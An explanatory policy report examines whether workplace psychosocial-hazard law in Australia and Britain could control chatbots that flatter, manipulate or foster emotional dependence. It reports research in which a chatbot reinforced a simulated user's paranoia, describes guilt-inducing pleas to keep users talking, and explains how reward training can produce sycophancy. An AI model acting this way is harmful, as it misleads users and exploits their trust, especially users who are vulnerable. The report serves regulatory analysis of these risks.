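# Regulating manipulative and emotionally harmful chatbot behaviour as a psychosocial hazard

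## What a psychosocial hazard is and how workplace law controls it

A psychosocial hazard is a feature of work that can harm a person's mental health, and sometimes their physical health. Examples include an impossible workload and a bullying supervisor. Safety law in several countries, including Australia and Britain, requires employers to look for these hazards and reduce the risk before anyone falls ill. The question is whether regulators could use the same method to evaluate and constrain chatbots that flatter users, manipulate them or foster emotional dependence. No regulator yet applies the full method to consumer chatbots, but parts of it appear separately in safety law, platform regulation and chatbot research.

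In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) simulated a conversation between two copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user inclined to paranoia and the other playing the chatbot. The simulated user began by saying that colleagues had left them out of a lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The chatbot went along with the suspicion, and the exchange grew more paranoid over ten turns.

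No human user took part, but people do bring such worries to chatbots. According to Dohnány and colleagues, estimates of the share who use general-purpose chatbots for companionship, emotional support or personal advice range from 2 to 24 per cent. They add that these products are not regulated as medical software because they are not marketed as medical products.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Safety law gives some ordinary words narrow meanings. The Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety (How to Manage Work Health and Safety Risks)* (2016) defines a hazard as a situation or thing that has the potential to harm a person, and its examples include bullying and repetitive work as well as forklifts and chemicals. Risk is the possibility that the harm happens when a person encounters the hazard, and a risk assessment must consider both how likely the harm is and how severe it would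 be. Exposure is how long, how often and how intensely the person encounters the hazard. A control measure is anything a business does to remove the hazard or reduce the risk.

When customers are often aggressive towards a clerk at a service counter, their aggression is the hazard. Her exposure depends on how many hours she spends at the counter, and how often and how severely customers are aggressive towards her. The harm might be an anxiety disorder, and the risk is the likelihood of that disorder combined with how severe it would be. Her employer could put up a screen, roster a second clerk or move the service online, and each of these is a control measure. The employer has a duty to act even if no one has been injured yet.

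This vocabulary is tempting to apply to chatbots because it separates hazard from exposure and harm. A tester could establish that a model flatters people without knowing how many hours any one person spends with it or how it affects them.

### The Australian model code

Australian authorities have worked out the method for mental health in some detail. Safe Work Australia, the national body that drafts safety policy, published a model code of practice, *Managing psychosocial hazards at work*, in 2022. The Commonwealth, states and territories approve their own versions of the code, and they, rather than Safe Work Australia, are responsible for enforcement. A business may depart from an approved code if its own method protects people at least as well, but a court may treat the code as evidence of what was commonly known about a hazard. The main duty falls on the "person conducting a business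 or undertaking" (PCBU), in most cases the employer.

Under the code, a psychosocial hazard must meet two conditions. It arises from, or in relation to, the design or management of work, the working environment, plant (the legal term for machinery, equipment, appliances and tools), or workplace interactions and behaviours; and it may cause psychological and physical harm. SafeWork SA's *Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work* (2026), the South Australian version in force since February 2026, has a clearer second condition: the hazard may cause psychological harm, whether or not it may also cause physical harm. Neither wording requires proof that the hazard has already injured someone. The listed sources are things a business designs, supplies or can influence, and they do not include the individual worker's frailty.

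Safe Work Australia lists fourteen common hazards. Ten concern the job and its setting:

- job demands
- low job control
- poor support
- lack of role clarity
- poor management of organisational change
- inadequate reward and recognition
- poor organisational justice (unfair or inconsistent decisions by management)
- traumatic events or material
- remote or isolated work
- a poor physical environment

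The other four concern conduct: violence and aggression, bullying, harassment (including sexual harassment), and conflict or poor working relationships. Some hazards cover more than their names suggest. Job demands can be too low as well as too high, low job control includes tightly scripted or computer-paced work, and reading about abuse can count as exposure to traumatic material.

The list of fourteen hazards is open to additions, and a newly recognised hazard can count without a new statute. By 2024 the Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety (Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work) Code of Practice* (2024) listed seventeen, adding job insecurity, fatigue and intrusive surveillance. Safe Work Australia also advises that how a business categorises its hazards matters less than whether managers and workers have the same understanding of what is happening and how it may cause harm.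 Whether any of the fourteen describes a chatbot's behaviour is a separate question.

### How stress becomes injury

According to the code, psychosocial hazards can cause injury through stress, which Safe Work Australia defines as the body's reaction when a worker perceives that the demands of work exceed their ability or resources to cope. The body releases adrenaline and cortisol, heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose rise, and energy shifts away from the immune system. Stress is not itself an injury, but it can cause one when it is frequent, prolonged or severe. The resulting conditions include anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, sleep disorders, musculoskeletal injury and chronic disease. A worker who has experienced violence at work and believes that nobody has controlled the risk may stay under stress for a long time, even if the violence never recurs.

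On this account, stress begins when a worker feels that a demand is too much. This is hard to apply to a chatbot that agrees with everything, because it makes few demands, and Dohnány and colleagues report that users typically underestimate sycophancy when it favours them. If flattery harms people, it probably does so in another way, such as by reinforcing a false belief or displacing friends who would have disagreed. Evidence that overwork makes people ill would then not show that chatbots harm them. However, the legal definition of the hazard does not mention stress, so it could still cover harm that arises in other ways.

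### The four steps

The method itself is a cycle of four steps: identify the hazards, assess the risks, control them, and review the controls.

A duty holder must identify every psychosocial hazard that it could reasonably foresee. Safe Work Australia suggests talking to workers, running anonymous surveys, watching how people do the job and treat each other, and reviewing records of injuries, complaints, hours worked, absences and exit interviews. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that there is no hazard, because workers may regard the hazard as part of the job, expect managers to ignore a report, or fear being blamed for it.

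The duty holder assesses who is exposed to each hazard and how long, how often and how severely they are exposed. A business may skip this step if it already knows both the risk and an effective control. Otherwise, it must consider how the hazards combine. A clerk dealing with an upset customer is more likely to be harmed if she is alone and cannot change how she works to calm the customer down. A short, severe episode does more damage to someone who has also had months of poor support.

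When choosing controls, the duty holder must also consider the design of the work, the systems for managing and supporting it, the layout of the workplace, the plant, how people behave towards each other, and the information, training and supervision provided. Any of these can create a hazard or help to control one. The business should test a control before relying on it, to check that it works as intended and creates no new risk.

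A business may review its controls routinely, but it must review them when a control is failing, when someone identifies a new hazard, and before any workplace change likely to create a risk that the existing controls may not handle. For a chatbot company, the closest equivalent to such a change would be replacing the underlying model, which can alter the product's manner overnight while its name and appearance stay the same.

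A PCBU must consult workers at all four steps. It must share relevant information with them, give them a reasonable chance to raise concerns, consider their views before deciding, and tell them the outcome. "Worker" includes contractors, labour-hire staff and volunteers. If workers have elected health and safety representatives, the PCBU must include them in the consultation. Representatives can pass on a complaint without naming the worker who made it. Consumers of a chatbot have no elected representatives and no shared workplace where they can compare experiences, so applying this method to them would need a substitute for worker consultation.

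### How much effort the law demands

A duty holder must eliminate psychosocial risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" and, where that is not reasonably practicable, minimise them to the same standard. Safe Work Australia's *The meaning of 'reasonably practicable'* breaks the phrase into two inquiries. The duty holder asks what it could do in the circumstances, and then whether it would be reasonable to do anything less. Five matters always enter the balance:

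- how likely the hazard or risk is to occur
- how much harm might result
- what the duty holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of reducing it
- whether those ways are available and suitable
- what they cost

A business may consider cost only after working out the extent of the risk and the options for dealing with it, and may reject a control because of cost only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Even then, it must use a cheaper alternative. The test is objective and depends on what a reasonable person in the duty holder's position would do, regardless of the duty holder's own finances. A business that cannot afford a control the test requires should not carry on the activity that creates the hazard.

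Safe Work Australia illustrates this with a company that stamps metal parts on a press. Workers change the heavy dies by hand and risk crushed or amputated limbs, as well as muscle and joint injuries. Stopping the work would remove the risk, but the company cannot make its product without stamping. Fitting guards to the old press would cost less than replacing it, but the company buys a computerised machine that needs no manual die changes and cuts out during maintenance. It does so because the injuries are severe and fairly likely, so the extra cost is unlikely to be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

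Psychological harm from conversation is harder to foresee and trace than an injury from a metal press, so what a duty holder should have known matters more. The law expects a duty holder to know what a reasonable person in the same industry would know, and Safe Work Australia lists published scientific literature as one source of that knowledge. The standard therefore becomes stricter as research accumulates, even if the law is not amended.

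### The hierarchy of controls

Safety law ranks controls by how little they depend on people behaving safely. Eliminating the hazard ranks first. Substitution (replacing the hazard with something less dangerous), isolation (separating people from it) and engineering controls (physical devices or processes) come next. Administrative controls, such as procedures, training and warning signs, rank lower, and personal protective equipment comes last.

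The ranking was developed around physical dangers, but the ACT Government's *How to Manage Work Health and Safety Risks* (2025), the general code for the Australian Capital Territory, includes psychosocial examples for most levels. Replacing computer control of a production line's speed with control by the workers is substitution. A barrier between staff and violent customers is isolation, and an IT system fit for its purpose is an engineering control on job demands. Under the code, a business may not use cost to justify relying only on changes in people's behaviour when a more effective control is available.

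Regulators took some time to decide whether the full hierarchy of controls should apply to mental health. In its 2022 model code, Safe Work Australia limited substitution, isolation and engineering controls to physical risks that contribute to psychosocial ones, though it already ranked administrative controls and protective equipment last. The Northern Territory went further in July 2023, when new regulations began requiring businesses to apply the hierarchy to psychosocial risks as they would to any other (NT WorkSafe, *Further amendment to new psychosocial regulations*). The Australian Government did the same in its 2024 code, which advises that controls should mainly address the design of work, not individual resilience. New South Wales followed in August 2025. In *Work Health and Safety Regulation 2025 (NSW)*, the lawyers McCartney and Knowles (2025) warn clients there that policies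 and employee counselling schemes will no longer be enough. Victoria has chosen a modified hierarchy, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Victoria's new psychosocial health regulations start December 2025*.

### Other frameworks

The international counterpart of the Australian code is ISO 45003, which the International Organization for Standardization published in June 2021. *Occupational health and safety management* (ISO, 2021) defines psychosocial risk as the likelihood of exposure to work-related psychosocial hazards combined with the severity of the injury or ill health they can cause. The hazards come from the organisation of work, from social factors, and from the work environment, equipment and hazardous tasks. ISO 45003 is guidance without legal force, and organisations use it alongside ISO 45001, the general standard for safety management. Besides preventing harm, it aims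 to promote well-being. ISO is now conducting a systematic review of the document.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a shorter list. Its *What are the Management Standards?* names six areas of work design: demands, control, support, relationships, role and change. Employers have a legal duty to assess the risk of stress at work and act on what they find, but they don't have to use the Management Standards to do so. HSE's *Tackling work-related stress using the Management Standards approach* (2017) describes the six standards as aspirational. HSE also distinguishes pressure, which can motivate people, from stress, the adverse reaction to too much pressure. Rules for chatbots would need a similar distinction, since people in distress often need reassurance and warmth.

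Much of this thinking draws on a theory of why some jobs make people ill. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, Karasek (1979) used national surveys from Sweden and the United States to argue that strain results from the interaction between a job's psychological demands and the worker's control over how to meet them. Rating demands and control as high or low gives four types of job, and the model predicts that those with high demands and low control are the most harmful. *The Demand–Control Model as a Predictor of Depressive Symptoms* explains that the model expects this combination to do more damage than the two effects added together.

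The evidence for this is fairly good but inconsistent. *Can psychosocial risk factors mediate the association between precarious employment* cites four reviews that support a strong relationship between high-strain work and clinical depression. Yet *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010) describes most research on the model as inconsistent, and *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation* reports that a search found 496 observational studies using the model, which differed widely in how they defined and measured high strain. Researchers who want to measure exposure to chatbots can expect the same problems with definition and measurement.

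The theory also fits chatbots poorly. A user can close the window, start a new conversation or tell the program to behave differently. Under the theory, this counts as low demand and high control, the safest of Karasek's four types, so any danger from a chatbot must come from something the theory does not measure.

### Sycophancy, manipulation and emotional dependence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Being polite or agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. In the lunch conversation, the chatbot supported the suspicion despite having no evidence about the colleagues' motives. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 such simulations and found that paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from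 user to chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of them designed to reinforce paranoia, so the result shows that such a loop can form but not how often it does.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. An example would be a chatbot that answers a goodbye with a guilt-inducing plea to stay. Because the definition depends on how the influence works, a regulator could apply it without first deciding whether a program has intentions.

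Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs that is hard to reduce and that displaces other people or activities. It can develop with a general-purpose assistant as well as with a companion chatbot, meaning one designed or marketed for an ongoing personal relationship. Unlike the other two, it is a condition of the user, so in the terms of safety law it is a harm, and the hazard would be whatever in the product encourages it. Dohnány and colleagues call such features "companionship-reinforcing behaviours", a term that covers sycophancy, imitation of human traits, replies that deepen a user's isolation, and tactics that prolong a conversation after the chatbot has answered the original query.

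These behaviours can appear without anyone designing them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage of training, people score samples of a chatbot's answers and developers use the scores to adjust the model. Scorers like to be told they are right, so validating answers tend to score well and the model learns to give them. Dohnány and colleagues call the general problem proxy failure. The score is a proxy for the user's long-term good, and a model can improve its score while serving the user worse, in ways that range from sycophancy to conduct resembling outright manipulation. They cite an experiment in which training meant to make answers more empathetic also made the models more likely to promote conspiracy theories and endorse users' mistakes. Companies also have a commercial reason to favour validation, since they want users' time and users may spend more of it with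 a chatbot that validates them. Developers can to some extent change how much a product encourages companionship and how readily it directs people back to other humans. Some attachment would probably remain, because fluent conversation alone is enough to make people treat a program as a person.

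## When a chatbot used at work already falls under safety law

Under safety law, a business that gives its staff a chatbot, or lets one direct their work, must manage the risk to their health as it would the risk from a machine or a bullying supervisor. In 2025, when Australian safety law had no specific rules for AI, the lawyers Betzien, Rountree and colleagues took this view in *Applying WHS principles to the regulation of AI in the workplace*. They suggest that a business could commit an offence through its software even if nobody intended the harm. They compare this to a Singapore case in which a company could not get out of contracts that an automated trading platform had made at about 250 times the market rate.

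It is less clear which chatbot behaviours an employer must look for, and whether the law also reaches the company that built the chatbot.

### The national guidance on AI

Safe Work Australia has published guidance on AI and digital technologies, which the law firm Thomsons dates to 23 July 2026. The guidance creates no new duty, and employers are to manage AI risks using the same four steps as for any other risk.

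Most of the hazards in the guidance come from software that manages people, for example by setting the pace of work, checking when they take breaks or making biased decisions about them. Automation can also leave workers with only the difficult tasks, or with little to do except review a system's output. A few examples are closer to the effects of a chatbot. Technology can reduce workers' access to supervisors, meaningful feedback from other people and everyday contact with colleagues. An assistant that answers every question immediately and approvingly could plausibly have all three effects.

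Safe Work Australia's list of psychosocial hazards does not mention flattery, emotional attachment or manipulation. The list is not exhaustive, so employers would still have to deal with these hazards if they could reasonably foresee them. But they would probably miss them if they only worked down the list.

The suggested controls include choosing software that prioritises safety, using protective settings, auditing the technology and training staff. Safe Work Australia also says that controls must be reviewed before certain changes, and gives a software update as an example. This is difficult when a chatbot runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier may replace the model without asking and the employer may find out only when staff notice the assistant behaving differently. An employer could negotiate for advance notice or the right to stay on an older version, but a small business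 may not get either.

### The New South Wales Act

New South Wales is the first Australian state to legislate specifically on the safety risks of AI at work, according to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, by the law firm Mallesons. The state's Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also listed software, but Parliament dropped the word after critics objected that it could cover email. A workplace chatbot is still covered because it is a form of artificial intelligence.

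The Act adds two duties, which SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* summarises. The new section 19(3)(c1) extends the employer's primary duty, so that a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Section 21A sets the same standard for the allocation of work by such a system. Under that section, a business must consider whether the allocation creates or results in:

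- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination in practices or decisions

Manipulation and emotional dependence are not among these risks, and section 21A would rarely cover them anyway because it concerns only how a system allocates work. A chatbot that drafts a letter and praises it to the user is not normally allocating work, unlike one that sends a courier to the next address. This is true even under the fairly broad reading of "allocation" in Holding Redlich's *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026), which includes how long a worker has to finish a task.

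Section 19(3)(c1) has no such limit. It covers any risk to workers' health from the use of the system, so it could apply to a sycophantic assistant. But inspectors have no checklist for sycophancy comparable to the four listed risks. The law firm Holding Redlich describes those risks as an audit mechanism and warns that a business that can't show it assessed them may be in breach even if nobody has been injured.

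Mallesons reports that many commentators think the primary duty already covered AI. The state treasurer told Parliament that the bill was meant to put the matter "beyond doubt". If the duty did already cover AI, the Act changes little for an employer whose staff use an ordinary AI assistant.

Neither duty has a start date yet, according to SafeWork NSW. The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for preparing guidelines began then. Those guidelines will govern a new power for union officials with entry permits to demand reasonable assistance in inspecting a digital work system when they suspect a breach. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the employer's duties must also wait for the guidelines. Holding Redlich advised in an early article that the duties need not wait. But according to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, all remaining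 provisions will start at least one month after the guidelines are published, and Mallesons reads most of the Act the same way. The regulator had not released the guidelines by 28 May 2026.

The Act may not last in its present form. The state opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next election, and the minister must review them if the national model laws come to cover the same matters. The consultation for Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) drew mixed opinions on the new duty. The final review, released in October, calls for a national strategy on AI, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from Australia's peak union body. The risks it lists are again surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and loss of control.

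### Whether the developer has a duty too

Safe Work Australia's guidance has one sentence about the companies that build these systems, which advises that designers of AI have duties under the model laws to make their products safe so far as is reasonably practicable. (The published sentence reads "with risks to health and safety", evidently a slip for "without".) It does not cite a legal provision, but the relevant one is probably the model Act's duty on designers of plant, substances and structures. Manufacturers, importers and suppliers have similar duties. Software is not a substance or a structure, so the duty seems to cover AI designers only if software counts as plant.

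Plant includes machinery, equipment, appliances and tools, as well as their components and anything fitted or connected to them. Software that steers a forklift could count as a component of the forklift. A chatbot in a web browser is a harder case. People call it a tool, but a court might limit that word to physical objects, like the other things on the list. It might equally give the word a wide meaning because the Act exists to protect people.

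Holding Redlich, discussing the employer's duty, describes digital systems as "not just tools or equipment, but rather a system of work". The word "just" suggests that software could be both. The classification matters because an employer must provide safe plant and safe systems of work, while the designer's duty covers plant but does not mention systems of work. SafeWork NSW notes that union permit holders could already inspect digital systems under a power covering any "work system, plant, substance, structure or other thing", but that list is too broad to show which category software belongs to.

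New South Wales could have settled the point but did not. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) puts the new paragraph directly after the one on safe systems of work and leaves the designers' duty unchanged. Neither SafeWork NSW nor Mallesons lists any change to that duty in the final Act.

If software is plant, the developer of a general-purpose assistant probably has a duty, because the design provisions cover plant that a designer could reasonably expect people to use at work, but the developer of a companion chatbot sold for home use probably does not. If software is not plant, a safety regulator may have to rely on whatever pressure employers can put on their suppliers. Other legislation could fill the gap. The Prime Minister has announced mandatory AI protections and a dedicated regulator to enforce them, according to the ACTU's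 *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*.

### Algorithmic hygiene

Occupational hygienists measure and control workplace exposures such as dust, noise and solvents. In *You vs. the Robot Factory*, Sadowski (2025) proposes extending their methods to software, an approach he calls "algorithmic hygiene". He wrote the article under a contract from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. He cites nanotechnology as a precedent. Safety researchers in that field set aside the hype, recognised that nanomaterials are chemicals and adapted their existing methods.

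Sadowski distinguishes an algorithm from the machine it may be part of. An algorithm has no physical substance, so it cannot crush or poison anyone by itself, though it can make a forklift more or less likely to hit someone. An algorithm can directly create a psychosocial hazard by changing how people work, what skills they need and how they relate to each other. He names workers' emotional attachment to chatbots as one source of hazard, whether or not the designers intended it. Attachment may also worsen another of his concerns, that workers trust an algorithm too much and fail to override it when it is wrong.

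He describes two ways to assess exposure. Hazard-side assessment needs no expertise in AI. It uses familiar methods, such as watching how people work, talking to them, running surveys and checking injury records. System-side assessment examines the algorithm, including its training data and whether it suits the place where people use it. His example is a ventilation system trained in dry California that malfunctions in humid Florida. For a chatbot, an assessor might ask whether the people who scored its answers during training preferred answers that agreed with them.

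Controls are similarly divided between the organisation using the software, which can redesign the work, and the developer, often an outside vendor, which alone can redesign the software. Sadowski, who suspects that some businesses adopt an algorithm for its "cool factor", also reminds employers that they can eliminate it if it is unnecessary or no better than a simpler alternative.

The framework comes from an informal literature review and conversations with practitioners, and Sadowski offers it as a starting point for research. It gives employers a sensible set of questions, but does not yet give them a way to determine when flattery is excessive.

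### The case for a wider set of laws

Karimova (2026), in *AI Systems at Work*, doubts that safety law is enough on its own and argues that governments need to combine it with employment, equality, and privacy and data protection law. For instance, a worker who suspects that an algorithm treated her unfairly may need a right to know that her employer used it and a right to appeal. The study is Working Paper 170 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, but the views in it are Karimova's own.

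Karimova studies robots, algorithmic management and smart monitoring systems, not chatbots specifically. She identifies three new or heightened psychosocial risks: intrusive surveillance, loss of autonomy, and excessive data collection combined with a lack of transparency. Her longer table of risks includes social isolation and reduced confidence in one's own abilities, both of which a flattering assistant might conceivably cause. The listed risk closest to manipulation is the "selective exploitation of workers' behaviour", which she places under intrusive monitoring.

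Her evidence is mostly about monitoring. In a survey of 1,273 American workers, 46 per cent of those who said their employer monitored their productivity "all the time" agreed that they worked too fast, compared with 15 per cent of those who said it was never monitored electronically. The survey cannot show that monitoring caused the difference, since high-pressure jobs may also be monitored more. It also has little bearing on an assistant that praises people and sets them no targets.

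Another of Karimova's arguments applies more directly to chatbots. She cites Cefaliello and colleagues, who object that some risks of AI emerge only during use and that even ISO 45003 does not account for them. Safety rules often assume that a designer can find and remove the risks before anyone uses a product. Risks that emerge later are a serious problem for any duty that ends at the design stage. They are less serious for the Australian employer's duty, which requires a fresh review whenever someone identifies a new hazard, although the employer still has to notice it.

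### An office with a flattering assistant

Suppose an insurance broker in Sydney gives its forty claims staff a general-purpose chatbot, which they use for six hours a day to draft letters and check their reasoning. It praises weak drafts and tends to accept the user's preferred reading of a claim. One employee pastes in a critical email from a colleague and asks whether he is undermining her. The chatbot agrees that he probably is. She stops showing her letters to him or to the team leader, her mistakes start reaching customers, and she has to deal with the complaints.

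The hazard is the assistant's uncritical agreement, and six hours a day is a lot of exposure. The possible harms include anxiety and a lasting conflict at work. Published research on sycophancy makes it harder for the broker to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

To assess the hazard, the broker could start by asking staff how often they still consult each other and checking whether complaints have risen since the assistant was introduced. To test the system, it could also give the assistant twenty old letters with known mistakes, count how many mistakes it points out, and then repeat the exercise while expressing confidence that the letters are fine. This test takes an afternoon and requires no access to the model's code.

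If the results are bad, the broker can stop using the assistant for judgements about claims or switch to a product that does better on the same test. It can also add a standing instruction to list faults before offering praise, if the product allows this. It can have the team leader read a sample of letters, and it can set aside time each week for staff to discuss difficult cases. Reading everyone's conversations with the assistant might uncover the problem faster, but it could amount to intrusive surveillance, which is itself a psychosocial hazard. Karimova's case for bringing in privacy law is strongest here.

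The broker cannot retrain the model. Only the developer decides which answers to reward in training, how the assistant behaves by default and when to withdraw an old version. The developer may also be able to see whether the same problem affects thousands of other workplaces. Sadowski expects vendors to respond to what buyers ask for, which is plausible when the buyer is a government department but less so when it is a firm of forty people.

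Even so, the broker cannot pass its duty on to the supplier. Holding Redlich advises that a business covered by section 21A must be able to explain how its system works and why it is configured as it is. This standard would be hard to meet for a language model. Karimova quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, conceding that the internal mechanisms of such systems emerge in training and are hard to understand. The broker can explain its settings and show its test results, but it cannot explain why the assistant sided with an employee in a particular case. If the remaining risk is serious and no available control reduces it enough, the broker should stop using the assistant for that work.

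### People who test models for a living

Some workers are exposed to harmful chatbot behaviour because their job is to find it. Developers and their contractors pay people to coax models into producing abuse, encouraging self-harm or manipulating a user who seems vulnerable. A tester may spend hours reading abuse, which can count as traumatic material under the Australian codes, and may also have to play the person being abused.

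In Australia, the ordinary duty covers testers whether or not software counts as plant, because the testing company employs them or engages them as contractors. The primary duty also protects workers whose activities a business influences or directs, so a developer that hires testers through an agency and tells them what to try would probably share responsibility with the agency. Once section 21A is in force, it could also apply if an online platform assigns the test conversations and scores testers on how many they finish.

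When a developer directs the testers itself, it controls both the software and the work. It can reduce how much harmful behaviour people have to read, but it can't just remove that behaviour beforehand, because the testers are there to find it. A second model can play the user, as in the simulated conversations that Dohnány and colleagues ran, so that people review only a selection of the results. Someone still has to read the worst conversations, and controls for that person include shorter shifts, a choice of topics, and a supervisor who doesn't treat distress as a sign that someone is unsuited to the job.

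## Whether a workplace duty can be extended to the public

Most people who talk to a chatbot are customers of the company that runs it, and safety law protects them less fully than workers. Section 19(2) of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put the health and safety of "other persons" at risk. The Act defines health to include psychological health, so in principle this duty could cover psychological harm from a chatbot conversation.

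### The duty to other persons

Britain has had a similar duty since 1974. Section 3 of its Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to run their business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people other than their employees to health and safety risks. The duty to employees in section 2 is wider because it also covers their welfare.

Neither country requires proof of injury. In 1993 the Court of Appeal in London upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over cooling towers that could have released legionella bacteria into the street. The possibility of danger was enough, so the prosecution did not have to show that any passer-by had inhaled the bacteria.

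The duty applies most easily to a business that offers a chatbot to its own customers. Suppose the Sydney insurance broker puts its flattering assistant on its website, where customers ask whether their claims are sound. The customers are "other persons", and answering them is part of the broker's work. If the assistant encourages a distressed customer to believe that the claims team is persecuting him, the broker has much the same problem as it had with its staff.

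The duty is harder to apply to the developer of a companion app. The Australian Act's separate duties on designers, manufacturers and suppliers cover only products for workplaces, so a court could infer that Parliament meant to leave consumer goods to consumer law. However, the developer runs the model on its own computers every time someone sends a message, much as a fairground operator runs a ride, and that looks like work carried out in the course of a business. But many of the largest developers do this work overseas, where an Australian or British safety inspector has little power. A safety regulator could plausibly use the existing duty against a local business that deploys a chatbot, but using it against a foreign developer would be legally untested.

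### A duty of care for social media

The closest precedent for a new duty is a British proposal about social media. In early 2018, Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create the communications regulator Ofcom, began arguing in blog posts for Carnegie UK Trust that Parliament should give social media companies a statutory duty of care. Their starting point was the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

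*Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) compares social networks to an office, a bar or a theme park. Woods and Perrin found this comparison more useful than the usual debate about whether a platform is a publisher. The owner of such a place must take reasonable care to keep people safe, but is not responsible for everything that happens there. Online, the company also writes the software that determines what users can do and encourages some kinds of behaviour. Woods and Perrin argued that companies should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable risks of these choices.

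Their draft duty has two parts, as in the 1974 Act. The operator of a service would have to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that users are "free from harm arising from its operation or use". It would owe a weaker duty to people who do not use the service, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her there.

They preferred a general duty to detailed rules for several reasons. So many things happen on a social network that nobody could write a rule for each. Companies change their software constantly, sometimes more than once a day, so a detailed rule would soon be out of date. Judging individual items, as broadcasting regulators do, would not work at the scale of social media. A general duty leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its product best, while a regulator decides whether those precautions are reasonable. It also makes the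 company pay for harm whose costs would otherwise fall on others. The 1974 Act had shown that such a duty could last, and an official review of safety law had found no case for radically changing it.

A statute could also fill a gap in the law of negligence. The courts are reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and a claimant must prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the damage. Woods and Perrin pointed out that under a regulatory duty, nobody has to prove what caused a particular person's injury. This would matter for chatbots too, since it is hard to show that a conversation, rather than an existing illness or a family crisis, caused a breakdown.

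The proposed regulator would work in a cycle borrowed from pollution control. It would agree on tests for harm with companies, users and civil society. The companies would run the tests, spend money on reducing the harm and test again. If the harm did not fall, or a company refused to cooperate, the regulator could impose sanctions. Woods and Perrin justified acting on incomplete evidence with a version of the precautionary principle that British government risk specialists developed in 2002. The principle applies when there is good reason to expect harm but too much scientific uncertainty to assess the risk with confidence, and it usually lets the activity continue under controls.

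At first the duty would have covered only services with more than about a million users. Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Internet Harm Reduction*, dropped that threshold, partly because a small service can be very dangerous to children. They noted that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules. They expected the regulator to ask less of a start-up than of an established company.

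However, the scheme would not have covered a private conversation with a chatbot. It applied only to services that displayed users' material publicly or to a large group, and Woods and Perrin deliberately excluded one-to-one communication. They were trying to stop users of a service from hurting each other, and had no reason in 2018 to consider a product that talked to users itself.

### What the Online Safety Act kept

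The British government adopted the idea of a duty of care in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. The law that followed, the Online Safety Act 2023, kept the risk assessments and codes of practice, and gave enforcement to Ofcom, as Woods and Perrin had suggested. But Parliament replaced the single general duty with narrower ones tied to types of content. Services must protect everyone from illegal content and under-18s from harmful content, such as material that promotes eating disorders, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026). Ministers had planned further duties about content that is legal but harmful to adults, but dropped them in 2022 after critics called them a threat to free speech.

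The Act therefore covers only some chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is covered only if it belongs to a service where users share material with each other, searches more than one website or database, or can produce pornography. These criteria have little to do with the danger to users. A lonely man who talks to a companion app every night gets no protection if the app draws only on its own model. If the developer adds a web search, the app may become a search service, but the resulting duties concern illegal content and children, not flattery.

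Ministers conceded in March 2026 that some AI services "remain unregulated" under the Online Safety Act (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The immediate cause was a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make sexual images of real people without their consent (Rei-Anderson, 2026, *Grokking the Online Safety Act*). Ofcom had some power over such products. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a note by the law firm Katten, describes investigations into the social network X over Grok and into the company behind another AI service, Joi.com.

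Parliament responded with section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can generate AI content. They may do so only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. They may not change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm, which already includes psychological harm. The requirement of illegality is the obstacle to regulating manipulative chatbots this way, because flattering someone or making them dependent is not a crime. Ministers must lay draft regulations or report on their progress by the end of December 2026.

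The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) identifies the same gap. Its example of dangerous but legal output is material encouraging suicide or self-harm, but encouraging suicide or serious self-harm can be a crime in Britain, so sycophancy is a clearer example. The firm also describes a separate power to restrict children's access to particular services or features, for example through curfews. Ministers could use this power to reduce a child's exposure to a manipulative chatbot without changing how the chatbot behaves.

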